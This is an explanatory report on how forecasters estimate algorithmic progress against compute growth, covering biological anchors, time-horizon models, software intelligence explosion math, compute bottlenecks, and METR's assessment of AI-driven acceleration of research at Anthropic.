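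Earlier data on capabilities are consistent with the idea. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and that these models improved two to three times as fast as others. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no external tools, though its data before 2024 were sparse. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a comment thread begun in 2024), looked at each company separately. OpenAI's index scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. OpenAI's acceleration therefore appears more than a year earlier in capability scores than in loss.

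### Data that would separate compute from methods

Raschka asks for OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP, which would be the most useful single addition. Separating all the explanations would take more:

1. The pretraining FLOP of each base model, with reinforcement learning counted separately. This would show how much of the lower loss could come from larger runs.
2. Losses for one fixed method trained at several sizes and tested on the same text. These would provide E and a, preferably from runs large enough to avoid a long extrapolation.
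3. The newer method's loss at the older compute budget, so that gains that grow with scale do not inflate the estimate.
4. Losses on several kinds of text per byte instead of per token, together with the share of code in the training data. Per-byte losses avoid the tokenizer problem, and several texts would reveal whether progress was specific to code.
5. Chip-hours, chip types and utilization for each run, including failed and restarted ones. Only these could show whether OpenAI got more FLOP from better systems or from more hardware.
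6. The dates when pretraining started and ended, to compare with the dates when researchers began using particular AI tools.
7. Benchmark scores with a fixed limit on output tokens. If METR's explanation is right, OpenAI's scores under a tight limit should show a break in 2026.

Companies may consider much of this too sensitive to publish. Faisal reports that Kaplan has proposed placing outside auditors inside AI companies to verify measurements on models the public cannot access. These auditors could also check the compute and utilization behind a loss curve without revealing them to competitors.

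## How forecasting models use the rate of algorithmic progress

Outsiders cannot yet tell how much of the falling loss of OpenAI's models came from more compute and how much from better methods. A forecasting model still needs a growth rate for each, plus a rule for turning effective compute into capability. Published models differ on all three, and an error in the rate of algorithmic progress alone can shift a forecast by a decade.

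### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra first estimated how much compute this would take with 2020 methods, using several comparisons with biology. The estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ FLOP, based on the computation in a human brain from birth to adulthood, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, based on the computation in all nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra weighted the estimates to produce a probability distribution, which the model uses to calculate the probability that a given amount of effective compute is enough.

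Three trends determined how quickly developers would move through that distribution.

| Variable | Assumption | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years | 1.32-fold |
| Spending | The largest run's budget doubles every 2 years after 2025 | 1.41-fold |
| Algorithms | Required FLOP halves every 2 to 3 years | 1.26- to 1.41-fold |
| Effective compute | Product of the three | 2.4- to 2.6-fold |

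These rates look very slow compared with the 15-fold annual growth in effective compute that more recent estimates imply. Over a decade, Cotra's assumption about algorithms reduces the required compute 10- to 32-fold, while threefold annual progress reduces it 59,000-fold. Cotra knew of the faster rate that Hernandez and Brown had measured for image classifiers but chose a lower one, partly because researchers may improve fastest at whatever they can easily measure, a possibility Epoch AI also mentions. The model's median date was around 2050, and the blogger Scott Alexander has argued that the slow rate for algorithms may have made that date more than a decade too late.

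In this model, a communication saving that keeps chips busier counts as an increase in FLOP per dollar. The model does not include a memory saving that only makes a larger run feasible, because it assumes that a developer with enough money can complete the run.

### Automating tasks by degrees

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, replaced the single threshold with gradual automation. Its central estimate was that training AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods, and that training AI able to perform 20 percent of them would take one ten-thousandth as much. Between these points, the share of tasks that AI can perform rises with effective compute. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute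 takes about 3.5 years.

Davidson's model lets the rates of hardware and software progress vary. Both improve with cumulative research, and each further doubling takes more work than the last. As AI takes over tasks, it adds to the research workforce, so hardware and software improve faster. Effective compute is the product of spending on the training run, FLOP per dollar and software efficiency. Faster gradient exchange gives a developer more useful FLOP per dollar, so a modeler who counts it there must leave it out of software efficiency to avoid counting it twice.

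GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, calculates spending within the model. Investors decide how much of the economy's output goes into chips, hardware research and software research, based on what they expect automation to earn. More effective compute lets AI perform more tasks, which raises output and pays for more chips. A communication saving therefore raises the useful compute from each chip and, by making chips a better investment, can also raise spending. A forecaster who enters the saving by hand and also raises spending would count the spending increase twice.

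### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates how much effective compute it takes to build an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model originally derived this requirement from METR's time horizons, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 or 80 percent, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

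*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) changed two inputs that had a large effect on its forecast. It shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 months, depending on the forecaster. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new pace. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

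The method's developers acknowledge its obvious weakness, which is that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. They therefore added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It extrapolates the amount by which uplift exceeds 1, so a rise from 1.5 to 2 and then to 3 counts as two doublings (0.5 to 1 to 2). Another method uses revenue.

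A forecasting model calibrated on observed time horizons already includes the effect of any systems gains that contributed to them. If better communication between chips helped developers train the language models that METR tested, that effect is part of the trend. Only a systems gain beyond the usual pace would justify a separate adjustment, and forecasters should count it as extra training or experimental compute.

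### Time horizons when compute growth slows

These models leave open whether algorithmic progress would continue at the same rate if compute grew more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive an answer from two equations. The first makes the time horizon Y depend on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute C:

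Y = F(A × C).

The second describes research, with E as the compute spent on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

A larger λ means that experiments are more productive, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ/Aᵝ. For that rate to stay constant, the numerator and denominator have to grow equally fast, so

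growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

Algorithms therefore improve at a steady rate only as long as experimental compute keeps growing. Let γ be the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1 percent more effective compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The time horizon's doubling time would rise from seven months, the trend at the time, to 14 months.

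Whitfill and colleagues checked γ with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family share the same training methods but differ in compute. After an adjustment for how each model split its compute between parameters and data, a single slope explained 95 percent of the variation within the families. They estimated γ at 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The evidence is thin because it covers only two families and the curve shows signs of flattening for the largest models.

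The same equations give an estimate of algorithmic progress. A seven-month doubling time is a continuous growth rate of 1.19 per year, and dividing by 0.454 gives a growth rate of 2.62 per year for effective compute. The paper attributes 1.265 of this to algorithms and the remaining 1.35 or so to training compute. The algorithmic share is equivalent to 3.5-fold growth a year, with a 95 percent interval of 2- to 37-fold. Unlike the estimates from pretraining loss, this estimate includes post-training.

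Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that. AI that completes one-month tasks half of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability on the same tasks, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them would have to happen during the slowdown. If γ declines with scale, as the flattening suggests it might, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

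The derivation treats experimental compute as the only input to research. In an appendix, the team adds human researchers as a second input, whose growth need not slow when compute growth does. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50, so leaving researchers out of the derivation makes little difference as long as they are human.

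Developments since then fit the rule less well. Under the rule, shortening the doubling time from seven months to the four that Kokotajlo assumed in April 2026 would require compute to grow about 11-fold a year instead of 3.9-fold, which is 1.75 times its former logarithmic rate. In a February review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he suspects better data was the reason. Experimental compute might have grown faster than training compute, but the rule would not capture that because it assumes the two grow together.

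In this model, a systems gain that raises utilization 1.25-fold in both training and experiments immediately lengthens the time horizon by about 11 percent. The additional experiments then lead to better algorithms, and with λ/β near 0.95 the total gain eventually reaches 22 percent, equivalent to two months of progress at the old trend. After that, growth continues at its former rate. Whitfill and colleagues had to estimate OpenAI's compute from its spending, with guesses about chips, prices and utilization, so their data could also contain an undetected gain of this kind.

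### Returns to research effort

Once AI does the research, software progress can increase the research workforce without more chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this feedback with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software here includes everything except the hardware, and a doubling means the same chips do twice as much useful cognitive work.

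If AI does all the research, a doubling of software also doubles the research effort per month. At r = 1, the next doubling needs exactly twice as much effort and takes the same time. In general, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 0.7, each takes 35 percent longer, so progress slows down, though software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year if the first doubling took a month. With r = 3, each takes only 63 percent as long: 30 days, 19, 12, 7.6 and so on. On paper, infinitely many doublings would then fit into 81 days. Physical limits would lower r long before that, but nobody knows how much progress would come first. Eth and Davidson call a self-accelerating process of this kind a software intelligence explosion.

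When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the logarithmic growth rate of software divided by that of research effort. Epoch AI estimates r at 1.4 for computer vision, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For four other areas, including computer chess and linear programming, its central estimates run from 0.8 to 3.5. Eth and Davidson adjust upward for post-training and for improvements in what models can do at all, reaching a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes the threshold of 1, because past progress took place while hardware was growing, and a fixed stock of chips would limit experiments.

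*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gets a value of 1 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. But the paper does not assume that AI already does all the research, so its condition for acceleration has two more factors:

r × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of log efficiency) > 1.

The last factor is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With r = 1, the condition holds if one more point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, after Claude models had gained 16 points. The paper considers that figure very likely too high, but even if it is right, the gain was only 9 percent per point. This suggests that progress was not yet accelerating by itself, although the gain per point seems to be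 rising.

That conclusion depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If progress is tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, instead of threefold, r rises to 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7 percent per point, below the 9 percent. The same engineers' reports would then be evidence that the threshold has already been crossed.

### How miscounted gains inflate r

Any factor that a forecaster wrongly includes in algorithmic progress raises r. The table assumes that research effort triples every year and that the historical value of r still holds when AI does all the research.

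| What the forecaster counts as algorithmic progress | Annual gain | r | Change in the time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold progress at constant compute | 3 | 1.00 | None |
| The same, plus a systems gain of 1.25 every year | 3.75 | 1.20 | 11% shorter |
| Davidson's example, at the newer compute level | 3.3 | 1.09 | 5% shorter |
| Davidson's example, at the older compute level | 2.5 | 0.83 | 15% longer |

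The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 in Davidson's example depends on growing training runs, so it disappears when the stock of chips is fixed. Correcting for this difference lowers r from above the threshold to below it.

Ho sees two errors in existing estimates. Most assume threefold progress, which Ho considers too slow, and correcting this raises r. They also credit researchers with gains that came from scaling up a few old inventions, and correcting that lowers r. Ho cannot say which error is larger, but leans toward expecting strong compute bottlenecks and now considers an explosion less likely than before.

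Systems gains are different because they are real even when hardware is fixed. Automated researchers who raise utilization get more compute for experiments and training from the same chips. Extrapolating such gains is a mistake because utilization has an upper limit.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows another way progress can stall. If two necessary processes each take half of the total compute, making one of them ten times as efficient improves overall efficiency by a factor of 1.82, and making it infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. AI is likely to help most where researchers can easily check the result, which is true of faster code but much less so of new architectures. Early automation could therefore produce a burst of gains in areas where the total possible gain is limited, and a value of r measured during that burst would be too high for the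 period after it.

The paper cites an experiment that shows this kind of exhaustion, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, the small model used in the speedrun contest. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding more, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up. Stronger models may keep making progress at higher levels of spending before they plateau.

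### Gains that need no extra compute

According to several replies to the bottleneck argument, automated researchers could make progress with a fixed stock of chips. They might find methods that improve small and large runs alike, or methods that scale much better than current ones and help even at today's compute. Ho thinks both kinds are hard to find, since human researchers would otherwise have found more of them, but cannot rule out that a much larger and smarter workforce would succeed. Automated researchers might also produce better data, such as better environments for reinforcement learning, which could raise capability without larger training runs.

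Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) deals with the compute needed for experiments. Economists often model two inputs that need each other, here research labor L and compute K, with the formula

speed of progress = (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p).

When p is negative, even unlimited labor cannot speed up software progress by more than a factor of 2^(−1/p). With p = −0.4, an estimate for American manufacturing, software could never improve more than about six times as fast as today. The limit is 32 times with p = −0.2 and 1,024 times with p = −0.1. Forethought argues that p for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because the manufacturing data describe adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones.

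Forethought also argues that research depends on experiments rather than on compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so developers can now run fewer experiments close to the size of the largest runs than they could a decade ago. Algorithmic progress has not slowed down over that period, which counts against the objection that only experiments of that size are informative.

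This addresses the concern about a shortage of experiments well, but it is less convincing on scale-dependent gains. Measured progress could have continued because the largest runs kept growing, which made older inventions like the transformer more valuable. The historical record doesn't show what would have happened if those runs had stopped growing. The most helpful experiment would be Davidson's comparison of old and new methods at the older compute level, repeated over several years.

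Forethought's and Ho's forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will at some point rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Ho puts the chance of similar progress in one year at perhaps 15 percent.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The newest evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from a small METR team that spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

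METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

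Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

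The factor of 1.9 applies to growth in the capability index, so one cannot simply multiply the annual rate of algorithmic progress by it. The index rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute. If effective compute used to grow 15-fold a year, from fivefold growth in training compute and threefold algorithmic progress, then for the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow about 170-fold a year. With training compute still growing fivefold, algorithmic progress would have to be about 34-fold a year, or about ninefold under the lower estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's actual growth in compute is not public, so these figures mainly illustrate how much the implied rate of algorithmic progress depends on the choice of METR estimate.

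Attributing 80 percent to AI is also open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. In a model that Tadepalli borrows from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

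If AI makes labor four times as effective and research compute stays the same, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If research compute also quadruples, progress becomes four times as fast, and labor accounts for 55 percent of the logarithmic gain. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent leaves 44 percent for AI, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is below half. METR's finding about training compute does not contradict this, because experiments use a separate part of the budget. A forecast in which chips are scarce has to separate the contributions of labor and compute, even if one could say that AI caused the larger research budget by making it worthwhile, because only labor's contribution could continue without more hardware.

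The attribution also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of capabilities progress from before AI contributed much, which counts as crossed only if the acceleration is plausibly due to AI and not to compute or other inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the early warning threshold.

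### The November update to the AI Futures Model

METR's findings led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically, about the result of attributing 80 percent of the increase to AI. With Greenblatt's exponents and fixed research compute, labor would have to be about 2.6 times as effective to produce this speedup.

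So large an effect was unlikely under their model. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, fewer than 4 percent of simulations had AI speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. The team kept the existing settings and looked only at the simulations that matched the new estimate. In these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This is the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. The forecast moved later when the simulations also had to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026.

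Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The filtered result deserves less weight than its precision suggests, because it relies on a small and unusual part of the model's predictions. The acceleration may instead have causes that the model leaves out. Lifland and colleagues looked for such causes but reached no strong conclusion. Tadepalli's argument, published later that month, concerns their main input, 1.7, which is too high if AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

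### A thousandfold rise in effective compute

A simple calculation shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a milestone requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, which with the γ of Whitfill and colleagues would make the time horizon about 23 times as long. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, and the time needed is

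ln 1,000 / ln 13.5 = 2.65 years.

| Assumption | Annual growth in effective compute | Years to a 1,000-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold algorithmic progress | 13.5-fold | 2.65 |
| Tenfold algorithmic progress | 45-fold | 1.8 |
| Threefold, with a single systems gain of 1.25 at the start | 13.5-fold after the gain | 2.57 |
| Threefold, wrongly adding 1.25 every year | 16.9-fold | 2.4 |
| Threefold, with compute growth slowing to twofold | 6-fold | 3.9 |
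| The same, with algorithms slowing in proportion | 3.3-fold | 5.8 |

A one-time systems gain brings the milestone forward by about a month. Mistakenly counting the gain again every year brings it forward by two and a half months, and by then the forecast overstates the developer's effective compute by a factor of 1.7. The error keeps growing, so it is larger in a ten-year forecast than in a two-year one.

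The choice between threefold and tenfold algorithmic progress makes a much larger difference, ten months. It also affects whether the required runs are feasible. At the threefold rate, training compute has to grow 54-fold. Starting from Grok 4, that would require a run slightly larger than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the size at which large dense runs begin to lose utilization. At the tenfold rate, compute has to grow only 15-fold, which would keep the run well below that size.

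The last two rows show how the forecast changes if slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. If compute growth slows to twofold a year and algorithmic progress continues as before, the milestone arrives 14 months later. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, as in the derivation by Whitfill and colleagues, it falls to about 1.7-fold a year and the delay is more than three years.
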